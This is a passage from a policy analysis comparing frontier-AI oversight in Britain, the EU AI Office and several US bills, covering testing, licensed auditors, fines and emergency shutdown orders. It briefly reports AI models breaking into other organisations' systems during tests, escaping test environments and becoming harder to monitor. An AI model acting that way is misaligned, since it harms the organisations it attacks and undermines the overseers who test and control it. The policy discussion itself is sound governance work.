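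Existing regulators have reason to doubt that ministers would fund a new one adequately. Mary-Ann Stephenson, chair of the Equality and Human Rights Commission, told a parliamentary committee in February 2026 that the commission's budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012. She described this as equivalent to a 35% cut, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. She thought the government should first give existing regulators enough money to do their work and cooperate with each other.

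At least 13 British regulators already deal with AI, and those that gave evidence preferred a coordinating body to one large AI regulator. They argued that AI is used in too many fields for one agency to understand them all. A peer who had served in the previous government took a similar view in the House of Lords on June 4, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). The peer wanted existing regulators to apply common principles and weigh those principles against their duties to support growth and innovation.

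This objection is stronger against a regulator for every use of AI than against one for frontier models. The three regulators at the February hearing, including the communications and data protection regulators, have no power to approve or refuse a new AI product before it goes on sale, so a frontier regulator would be doing a job that none of them can do now. It would still have to settle where its responsibilities end. If a chatbot starts giving dangerous medical advice, the cause could be the model, the company that built the product or the clinic that uses it, and a different agency might be responsible in each case. Elizabeth Denham, then the outgoing information commissioner, told MPs and peers that regulators needed to share information and carry out compulsory audits to stop technology companies "running one regulator against another".

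Supporters of a new regulator also disagree about who should set the limits. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, from September 2026, quotes the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, as saying that a single regulator should "set policy" as well as enforce it. The business committee would leave the central decision to ministers. Ministers are accountable to Parliament, but one who wants investment could loosen a limit just before a large company's launch.

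Separating the two bodies would also slow the response to risks. The institute would have to pass each warning to the regulator, whose staff would need to understand it and hear the company's reply before acting. A power to issue short emergency orders would help, but somebody would still have to decide which warnings justified one.

Setting up the regulator could take much longer. The government proposed a new regulator for online harms in April 2019, but Parliament did not pass the Online Safety Act until 2023. By then ministers had dropped the plan for a new body and given the job to Ofcom. They could also give AI to an existing regulator if speed mattered more to them than a purpose-built body. The campaign group ControlAI would save time in a different way, by building the regulator on the institute itself.

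### Promises of legislation

British governments have spoken increasingly in favour of binding rules since early 2024. In February that year, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government expected that every country would eventually want mandatory measures for highly capable AI, but it thought existing regulators were enough for the time being. In its manifesto for the July election, Labour promised binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The new government repeated the promise in its first King's Speech, which sets out a government's legislative plans, but did not commit to a bill in that session of Parliament.

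In January 2025 ministers told the Commons science committee that they agreed AI needed its own legislation and would soon consult on proposals. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* says they also promised to put the institute on a statutory footing. But the stated purpose was to strengthen the institute's voluntary work with developers, so the promise did not imply a power to stop a release. In the same month Prime Minister Keir Starmer wrote that Britain would "test AI long before we regulate". Ritchie and colleagues suggest that ministers may have feared losing investment, particularly from American companies.

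The government was still preparing its consultation in August 2025, when the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed five tests for a future bill. One concerned who would decide what "safe AI" means, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025). In April 2026 Narayan said in a written answer, recorded in Hansard, that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use, and that the AI Security Institute's job was to build up evidence about the risks.

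Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, had not produced the bill by September, Mondaq reported. Members of the Lords tried to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to let a minister order the shutdown of AI systems or data centres in a catastrophe. The government rejected the idea. The Cabinet Office said that Britain could not "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access would not stop people from developing or misusing the systems elsewhere (Mondaq, 2026). That objection holds for a model that people can download abroad, but it is much weaker against suspending a service inside Britain, because suspending it could still protect the people and hospitals that use it.

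In October Narayan announced that the government would use frontier AI to strengthen cyber defences, consider stronger legal protections and prepare for serious incidents involving autonomous systems. Two pilot schemes had already helped find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in government computer systems, ITPro reported, and the institute was again receiving major American models before release. Ministers were also looking at how organisations could identify and report AI incidents and near misses under the cyber bill.

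Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute complained that none of this added a regulatory power. Her complaint is hard to dismiss, because the government had promised only to consider or explore most of the legal changes. She also pointed out that incident reporting, the most modest of these changes, might apply only to essential service operators that suffer an attack. In that case, a hospital would have to report that an AI agent had broken into its network, but the company that built the agent would not have to report anything.

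The business committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament, and its chair, Liam Byrne, raised the subject with Prime Minister Andy Burnham on November 30. Burnham's four principles included independent verification, but no regulator to require it. According to Byrne's transcript, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham suggested that the independent experts who check developers' work might even sit inside the companies' laboratories. Byrne asked whether the companies would go along with the principles, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence. Burnham answered that he had spoken to leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry had told him governments needed to intervene.

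## The case for one body that both tests and enforces

The European Union has already made a choice that Burnham was still putting off in November. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, both evaluates advanced models and enforces the law on the companies that build them. The office has had its enforcement powers only since August 2, 2026, so it has little record to judge. But the law is detailed enough to show how a case would run from the first question to a fine.

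### From a question to a fine

In the European Commission's consolidated text of the EU AI Act, the main powers are in Article 91 (requests for information), Article 92 (evaluations), Article 93 (corrective measures) and Article 101 (fines). The Commission formally holds most of these powers, and the AI Office does the work.

Suppose a company sells access in Europe to one of the most advanced general-purpose models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". The company must address large-scale dangers, which according to The Brussels Times include cyber-attacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Security researchers then report that the model will guide a beginner through an attack on a water company.

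The AI Office can start with a "structured dialogue", in which it discusses the problem with the company, or go straight to a request under Article 91. It doesn't need to suspect a breach. The Commission may ask for the documents the Act already requires the company to keep, and for anything else it needs to judge whether the company is complying. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

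The office can evaluate a model under Article 92 only if the company's answers were not enough to judge compliance, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, for instance after a formal alert from its scientific advisers. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can then demand access to the model, including its source code.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the detailed procedure, allows this access to cover the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the computers that run it, and everything the company's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logs that would record what the testers did. The UK institute can ask for these things, but a developer can refuse.

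If the tests confirm the researchers' report, the Commission can take three kinds of measure under Article 93. It can tell the company to meet its basic duties, such as those on documentation and copyright. It can require the company to reduce the risk, but only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Or it can have the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The company may offer a remedy during the dialogue, and the Commission can make that offer binding and close the case. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, under which companies often settle an investigation by promising to change their behaviour.

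Fines under Article 101 apply to a company that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently. They also apply if it ignores a request for information, gives a misleading answer, denies the testers access or fails to carry out a measure. Christoph gives a lower maximum for withholding information or access, but the text of Article 101 has one ceiling for everything:

maximum fine = €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher

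The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion therefore faces a fine of up to €600 million. For providers with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which is 30% of a year's revenue for a start-up with a turnover of €50 million, although the Act also requires fines to be proportionate.

For a large company, a fine of 3% of annual turnover is about eleven days' sales. A developer racing a rival might accept that to launch first, and would probably worry more about losing the European market. Edwin Weijdema of the data-management company Veeam, quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, expects more corrective orders than major fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until its compliance can be proven could hurt more than a fine.

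Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The Court of Justice of the European Union can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### Models not yet on the market

The Commission's powers are weakest before a model is released. The European Commission explains that the rules apply to companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market. Recital 97 of the Act, quoted in *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (2024), excludes models that a company is still using only for research, development and prototyping. A company can therefore argue that the Commission has no right to test its next model until launch.

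The Commission seems to accept most of that argument. One of its officials, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model got out of the test environment and affected the EU market. Some lawyers think even this goes beyond what the law allows, because they read the research exemption as covering everything that happens during testing.

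Two provisions apply before a model is launched. Companies must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The July regulation also lets the Commission issue an urgent interim order to keep a model off the market, but only if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the company has broken the Act.

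This could leave the Commission able to stop a launch without a clear right to examine the model first. It would have to rely on what the developer had told it, on leaks, or on tests of an earlier version. It would also struggle to say which rule a company had broken if most of the rules don't yet apply to the company's model. The interim power may still give developers a reason to offer access early, to avoid a dispute on launch day with an authority that knows little about the model. But Parliament could not give Britain a right to pre-release testing just by copying the EU's text.

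### The first requests

The AI Office used Article 91 within a month, sending information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers in the EU, dates the first letters to August 24, 2026, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives August 29, which can't be right, because Borak (2026) had already reported the letters on August 26 in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

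Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had to answer questions about safety and about 20 had to answer questions about copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The safety questions covered security, independent testing and how the companies monitor models after release. The Commission enclosed guidance on how outside evaluations should work. Virkkunen said this was because the models had become so advanced that they were increasingly hard to assess.

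The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, a company may leave a simple request unanswered, as Mondaq explains, but Article 101 has no such exception for providers of AI models. The letters were only a preliminary step before any formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

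The Commission at first declined to name the recipients. dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that on October 9 Virkkunen confirmed they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies. The two American companies' models had broken into other organisations during tests that summer, and the companies had already voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the incidents. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), relying on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

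In November the Commission wrote again to ask how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. In December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

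The Commission began enforcing its law on large online platforms, the Digital Services Act, at roughly this pace. Christoph recalls that it opened proceedings against X within months of the law's main duties taking effect in August 2023, and that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. He thinks the platforms still took the law more seriously once the Commission began asking detailed questions.

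### Advisers, complaints and whistleblowers

The AI Office has outside help in finding problems. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 60 independent experts who advise the Office on the most advanced models. Most work at universities, and all serve for two years in a personal capacity. No country may have more than three members. The members include Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers, and Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the 2025 proposal to keep Britain's testers separate from its regulator. The panel held a special meeting on October 9 about models escaping control and AI systems improving themselves.

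Besides giving advice, the panel can issue a "qualified alert", which is one of the grounds for an evaluation under Article 92. It can also ask the Commission to demand information that the panel needs for its work, and its members can carry out evaluations for the Commission. But the Commission decides in each case whether to act, and the panel can't give orders to a company.

Outsiders have three ways to report a problem:

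- The complaints tool is for anyone who suspects that a company supplying or using an AI system has broken the Act. Complainants have to identify themselves, and Help Net Security notes that the tool doesn't cover the duties of model providers.
- Businesses that build products on someone else's model can complain about that model's provider, also under their own names. They have to explain why they think it broke the rules, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).
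- The whistleblower tool is for engineers, contractors and others with a professional connection to a provider. They can stay anonymous and still answer the office's follow-up questions through a secure inbox.

A hospital that only uses a chatbot, or a trade union whose members work with one, can therefore complain about the chatbot but has no formal channel for complaining about the underlying model.

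The Advisory Forum is meant to bring in a wider range of views. According to the European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum*, the forum has 174 members from industry, academia and civil society, chosen from more than 700 applicants, who advise the Commission and the AI Board on how to apply the Act. Five organisations have permanent seats: the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity, and three bodies that write technical standards. No trade union has a permanent seat, so any union on the forum had to apply for an ordinary one, which lasts two years and can be renewed once.

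Civil-society groups worry about the balance of membership on the EU AI Act's Advisory Forum. *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), by ECNL, a non-profit legal centre with a seat on the forum, reports that 36 members, about a fifth of the total, are registered as non-profits. It also criticises the Commission for taking nine months after applications closed to choose the members, and so missing their advice on several sets of guidelines. In November the forum elected two chairs, one from a digital-rights organisation and one from a Portuguese AI company. The forum can give opinions, but unlike the Scientific Panel it has no formal role in starting an investigation.

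### Why put both jobs in one office

A single body can use test results to decide what to enforce, and use what it learns from enforcement to decide what to test. If a company tells the AI Office that its model refuses all requests for help with hacking, the staff who read that claim can ask the office's own testers to check it, and the testers can point out which question the company avoided. In Britain, under the business committee's plan, the same exchange would take place between two organisations with different managers, budgets and rules on confidential information.

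In November several campaign groups wrote to the EU's leaders that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The groups wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, Uuk reports. A regulator without its own testers would have to borrow another body's staff or accept the company's word.

If the DC-10 crash investigators had worked for the regulator, they would not have had to persuade a second agency to order the repair of the cargo door. But they would still have had to persuade their own managers, and a disagreement inside one office is easier to keep quiet.

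Combining testing and enforcement in one body also saves scarce staff. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the AI Office's safety and compliance teams have about 70 people between them. If the EU put these teams in separate bodies, the enforcers would need to hire their own specialists to understand the testers' reports.

Enforcement powers also make it harder for companies to refuse to cooperate. Anthropic broke no law and faced no penalty when it kept a model from the UK institute's pre-release tests in September. But when the AI Office found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary documents inadequate, it had the legal power to insist, and both companies replied. Nobody outside the Commission knows whether the replies were useful, so this is evidence that legal powers get companies to answer, but not yet that they lead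 to better knowledge.

A body with powers can also reward cooperation by using them less. Most of the leading developers have signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which describes one way of complying with the Act. Christoph explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, signatories are trusted more, while companies that haven't signed can expect more requests for information and will have to give more detail. The UK institute can't offer a similar reward because it doesn't impose requirements that it could relax.

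### ControlAI's plan for Britain

The campaign group ControlAI wants to turn the UK institute into a regulator much stronger than the AI Office. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes three licences:

| Licence | Who needs it | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train | Detailed plans for reducing risk, including how to shut the system down |
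| Computing | Cloud companies and data centres that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second | Tracking hardware and knowing who the customers are |
| Application | Developers who build on a licensed model | Checks on changes to the model, with automatic approval if they add no significant capability |

The training licence would close the gap in the EU's powers, because a developer would need permission before it had a model to release, and the regulator could refuse if the plans were poor. But the thresholds would cover many more companies than the 2025 proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which suggested starting at 10²⁶ operations. The computing threshold for data centres is even lower in practice. A data centre running constantly at 10¹⁷ operations a second would take just over three years to perform 10²⁵ operations. ControlAI would still require it to have a licence,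 presumably because a developer could spread its training across several sites.

The proposal would also ban developers from building models of any size that surpass human intelligence in general tasks, escape their test environments, or improve other AI systems. An AI Security Board, advised by a group of scientists, would set the thresholds and could order a shutdown.

The plan would go as far as banning the use of AI to improve AI. The UK institute told Burnham in November that companies were already using AI to build their next models, so the ban would prohibit something leading developers now do routinely. ControlAI considers the ban necessary because it believes that AI more capable than people could cause human extinction. Someone who thinks that risk is remote would say the ban gives up a great deal for little benefit. Even someone who shares the worry might doubt that Britain could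 enforce the ban on companies that train their models in the United States or China.

ControlAI argues that the government has already promised to move the institute from an advisory to a statutory role. Ministers did promise a statutory footing in January 2025, but it did not include any power to license or shut down a model.

A combined body could be less strict than this. Parliament could give the institute powers close to the AI Office's, with a clearer right to test before release, and leave out the licences and bans.

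### Would companies become defensive?

People who prefer a voluntary institute fear that developers will stop sharing their doubts with anyone who can fine them. The Commission has tried to avoid this. It calls its technical discussions with companies the "first tool of choice" and said before August that it would continue and perhaps intensify them, while keeping its formal powers in reserve. Mätzler, who saw the earlier discussions from the companies' side, describes the approach up to then as very cooperative.

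But there are already signs of the behaviour that critics predict. Mondaq sensibly advises companies to review their answers thoroughly in-house before sending them, given the penalties for mistakes. An engineer's tentative concerns will probably be cut in that review. The Commission has five years to fine a company for a breach, and under the July regulation even an invitation to a structured dialogue, the friendly stage of the process, restarts that period, so a cautious lawyer would want to attend the dialogue.

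The law could soften this effect. Article 101 already requires the Commission to take a company's commitments into account when it sets a fine. Parliament could go further and rule out fines for weaknesses that a company promptly reports and fixes, but keep them for weaknesses it hides. That would help with honest mistakes, but a company with a serious problem and a launch date to meet might still keep quiet.

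If a body can examine a model as freely as the company's own staff do, it can find many weaknesses without being told about them. It will rely more on the company to be candid about things that are hard to see from the model itself, such as a near miss during training. Whistleblowers can supply some of this information, but usually only after something has gone wrong.

### The Commission as a political body

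The other objection is that the Commission, which runs the AI Office, is led by politicians and also makes trade policy and promotes European industry. Virkkunen, who is responsible for enforcing the Act, said in October that the most important thing was to speed up the creation of European models, so that Europe would not depend on American and Chinese ones. The AI Office itself helps European AI companies find customers. This is uncomfortably close to the role of the old US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

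Political pressure could make the Commission harsher or more lenient. An American company might suspect that a harsh decision was meant to help its European rivals, while the Commission might go easy on the company to avoid a quarrel with the US government. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price".

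The Act offers some protection against the first danger. The AI Office must consult the member states before an evaluation. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing, after checking any contracts they had with AI companies over at least the previous year. A company can also challenge its fine in court.

There is much less protection against a Commission that does too little. If it fines no one, the court has nothing to review under Article 101. The Scientific Panel can raise an alert, but the Commission may choose not to follow it up. A separate institute that was free to publish its results would have an advantage here, because the public could see if the regulator ignored them.

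However, this argument is more about where to put the body than whether to combine its two jobs. The EU could move the testers and enforcers together into an agency outside the Commission, with its own budget and a duty to publish its findings. Britain would also have to decide where to put such a body. ControlAI calls its proposed regulator independent but would place it under a government department.

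## American proposals for a federal regulator and licensed private auditors

Public employees do at least some of the testing under the EU's law and the main British proposals. Several bills in the US Congress would leave most testing to private auditors, which the bills call independent verification organizations. The government would license the auditors, the largest AI companies would have to hire one, and a federal official would supervise them. Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026.

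Supporters hope this delegated model will solve a staffing problem. A government that can't match AI companies' salaries could let auditing firms compete for the engineers and make AI developers pay for the audits. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the model, adds that AI changes too fast for the law to rely on any single test. Competing auditors could keep improving their methods, and the government could withdraw the licence of any auditor whose work was poor.

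### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put the model into a draft called the Great American AI Act, which they released on June 4, 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the US center would have licensed the auditors. It would have received $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, collected fees, and been allowed to pay technical experts above the normal civil service scale. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have needed a licensed auditor. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the audits would have been twice a year, with fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking the rules.

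The draft would also have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but concluded in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that it would do more harm than good without changes to the part on state laws.

As a single bill, the 269-page draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Obernolte and Trahan therefore split it up, and on July 23 they introduced the part on frontier safety as the FRONTIER Act. It gave the licensing of auditors to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of those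 below it:

- A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It must publish a report on each new model and tell the Under Secretary about serious safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It must publish a safety plan and pay an outside auditor to check each year that it follows the plan.
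- A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. It must hire a licensed auditor to judge whether the plan is good enough.

The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds but not lower them, so if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could extend the law to cover them.

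Suppose a licensed auditor finds that a very large developer's model will help plan an attack on a power grid, and that the developer's monitoring misses it. The auditor sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't withhold it. The developer can keep selling the model throughout the process, but it has 14 days to say what it will do, and the auditor then has seven days to say whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send its own account to the Under Secretary.

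An auditor who believes that a catastrophic risk is imminent must refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. After a referral, the Secretary can suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) for the July bill, a provisional order lasts 45 days and a final order 90 days, and the Secretary needs a new finding to renew it. A developer that defies an order faces fines of up to $10 million a day.

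The bill leaves a wide gap in enforcement between a serious weakness and an imminent catastrophe. The July text sets fines for refusing to hire an auditor, denying it access or misleading the Under Secretary, but none specifically for ignoring the auditor's recommendations. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the bill left developers to decide whether to release models that pose a serious threat. Even Fathom, which welcomed the bill, wanted the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems early.

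The July bill also kept the ban on state rules about frontier safety audits, transparency and incident reporting, but removed its end date. Illinois had just adopted a law requiring third-party audits of the largest developers. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* predicted that safety campaigners would no longer accept a federal deal without such audits. The July bill included them, but Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out that the ban on state rules would take effect immediately, while the market for federal auditors would take years to set up.

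On November 19, Trahan changed course and outlined a revised bill that would let states keep stricter laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) reported the change a week later, when the bill's text had not yet appeared. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the outline also adds a category of catastrophic risk for AI that can train its own more capable successor. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version.

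### FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE compared

Two stronger proposals followed within weeks. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and one House Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, compares both with the revised FRONTIER Act. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

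The table includes a fourth bill, the American AI Security Act, because it states most clearly what happens if the government runs out of time. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on November 10. The bill would have the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and cybersecurity, review models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

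| Bill | Who tests | Who can block a release | If testing is late | Where the powers sit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | Licensed private auditors | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order (July text) | The release can go ahead, because audits follow a calendar and not the launch (July text) | A new Under Secretary of Commerce (July text) |
| MONITOR | Licensed private auditors | The regulator, by withholding approval | The model waits for approval | A new regulator in Commerce |
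| SAFE draft | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary | Testing must come before release or internal use | Commerce, with some powers for the US center |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA | The government, since release generally depends on following the NSA's recommendations | The developer may release the model | Commerce writes the rules and the NSA reviews |

The SAFE draft differs most from the delegated model. Its evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally, which matters if the company plans to use it to build the next model. The draft would also let the US center limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a set amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took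 against other people.

MONITOR keeps private auditors but gives the regulator the final decision on every covered release. Hashim and colleagues see it as putting the Trump administration's current approach into law. The administration used export controls to cut off Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June and also asked OpenAI to limit a new family of models to vetted partners, as Lau and colleagues describe. Under a licensing law, companies would at least know in advance what they had to prove. The July version of FRONTIER would instead have made its emergency orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe.

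### Deadlines and untested models

Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could take another 30. If the government still hadn't finished, the developer could release the model anyway. The deadline protects companies from waiting months for a decision, but a government short of testers would let models through without examining them properly, most likely when several companies released models at once.

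The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raised a problem with an earlier blueprint in which the US center would review models before release. The requirement would bind companies only as far as the center could carry out the reviews, so the center would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

Hashim and colleagues mention no deadline in MONITOR or SAFE after which a model could go ahead untested. If the bills have none, a shortage of testers would delay safe models along with dangerous ones. Companies would press the regulator to hurry, and if the queue were long, it might start approving models after a cursory look. A compromise would be to set a deadline that the regulator could extend only if early tests found something worrying. The regulator would still need enough people to run those early tests on every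 model.

### Would private auditors add capacity quickly?

A licensed auditor could pay market salaries and wouldn't need Congress to approve its budget each year. Under the July bill, it could also hire specialists for part of an assessment, such as biologists to examine a model's knowledge of pathogens, but it would remain responsible for the whole assessment. If the number of frontier developers grew, new auditing firms could enter the market.

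However, under the July timetable, the first compulsory assessment might not start until about 18 months after the bill became law. The Under Secretary had 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers then had up to a year to hire an auditor after the first suitable one was licensed. The wait could be longer if the Under Secretary did not license an auditor as soon as the rules were ready. Hashim and colleagues criticise the SAFE draft because most of its measures would also take 18 months to come into force. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders under SAFE would begin almost at once.

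Gottheimer doubts that private testers could replace the government. He told a Washington audience in November that they lacked the capacity and the security clearances. An auditor without clearances might find that a model can write a convincing attack plan, but be unable to tell whether it would work against a classified defence.

The Institute for Security and Technology argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones. One public team could get to know five companies well, and the US center already tests their models. Private auditing makes more sense for routine work that takes a lot of time but doesn't require secret knowledge, such as checking that a company has followed its own security procedures.

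### When the audited company pays

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and could presumably hire a different one when the contract ended. Because there are so few potential clients, an auditor that offended one could lose much of its income. It might therefore soften its findings without falsifying anything, for example by describing a serious flaw as a moderate one or accepting the developer's explanation for a bad test result.

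Companies also pay their own financial auditors. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, for consulting as well as auditing, and collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts. Congress responded by creating a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies and by restricting the other services auditors could sell to their audit clients. But it let companies keep paying their own auditors, which suggests lawmakers thought close supervision could make the arrangement tolerable.

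The FRONTIER Act relies on supervision too. Under the July text, a developer can't make payment for the annual audit depend on the result, and neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The Under Secretary has to write rules on licensed auditors' conflicts of interest and funding, and must be satisfied that an applicant is independent of the AI industry. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, would report on the auditors' independence every year.

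These rules deal well with an auditor who owns shares in its client or gets a bonus for a good report, but do much less about an honest auditor who wants next year's contract. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic proposed a similar rule in its own draft bill, which would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the outcome. Under that draft, a federal judge would decide whether to halt a model, at the Commerce Department's request.

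The threat of losing a licence gives auditors a reason to be strict. Under the July bill, the Under Secretary must revoke an auditor's licence if the models it has verified prove inadequately protected. The auditor can keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended a remedy that the developer didn't carry out. A nervous auditor might therefore report every flaw it could find, leaving the Under Secretary to work out which ones mattered. But catastrophes are rare, so a lenient auditor could collect fees for years before anything exposed it.

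The bill protects licensed auditors from lawsuits over catastrophic harm except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, and an auditor that followed the rules can't be guilty of such misconduct. Without this protection, insurers might refuse to cover auditors and few firms would apply for a licence. But victims' lawsuits would put little pressure on auditors, so the Under Secretary would have to do nearly all the work of keeping them honest.

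The most useful check on auditors may be the Under Secretary's power to order a fresh assessment at any time, including one to reproduce an auditor's findings. If the Under Secretary used it often and without warning, auditors would know that somebody might check their work. But the government would need its own skilled testers to do this, even if it delegated the original tests to private auditors.

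Congress could also take the choice of auditor away from the developer. The July bill already makes large developers pay a registration fee. A similar fee could fund the audits, and the Under Secretary could assign an auditor to each company. Auditors would then compete to satisfy the government, which is closer to what Fathom says it wants from the market.

Under the July bill, even a perfectly independent auditor would have the difficult task of judging whether a developer's precautions are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The British business committee wanted ministers to decide how much risk society should accept. Under the bill, a private firm would in practice make much of that decision, using methods the Under Secretary had approved. It might have to weigh a new medicine against a small chance of a deadly cyber-attack. The government could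 narrow the auditor's discretion by setting specific limits, as the SAFE draft proposes. Hashim and colleagues write that the revised FRONTIER Act still contains no binding federal safety standards.

### The White House Accord

Some companies are due to hire outside auditors before Congress passes any legislation. On September 29, 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. The accord relies mainly on voluntary measures, including the use of internal and external auditors to assess safety, according to the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). In early December, the White House gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire the external auditors.

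MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports that Trump called the agreement "morally binding". A company can ignore it without breaking the law. Under the July FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a very large developer that refused to hire an auditor could be fined up to $1 million a day. Schiff argued that a voluntary system would be hard to sustain because a more careful company could fall behind its competitors.

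The accord could still make a later law easier to carry out, because auditors would gain experience and developers would get used to showing outsiders their internal records. It could also give the first auditors, whom the companies would choose, an advantage when the government began to issue licences. A future Under Secretary would then have to decide whether firms that had worked for the industry on its terms were independent enough.

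### Where the US center would sit

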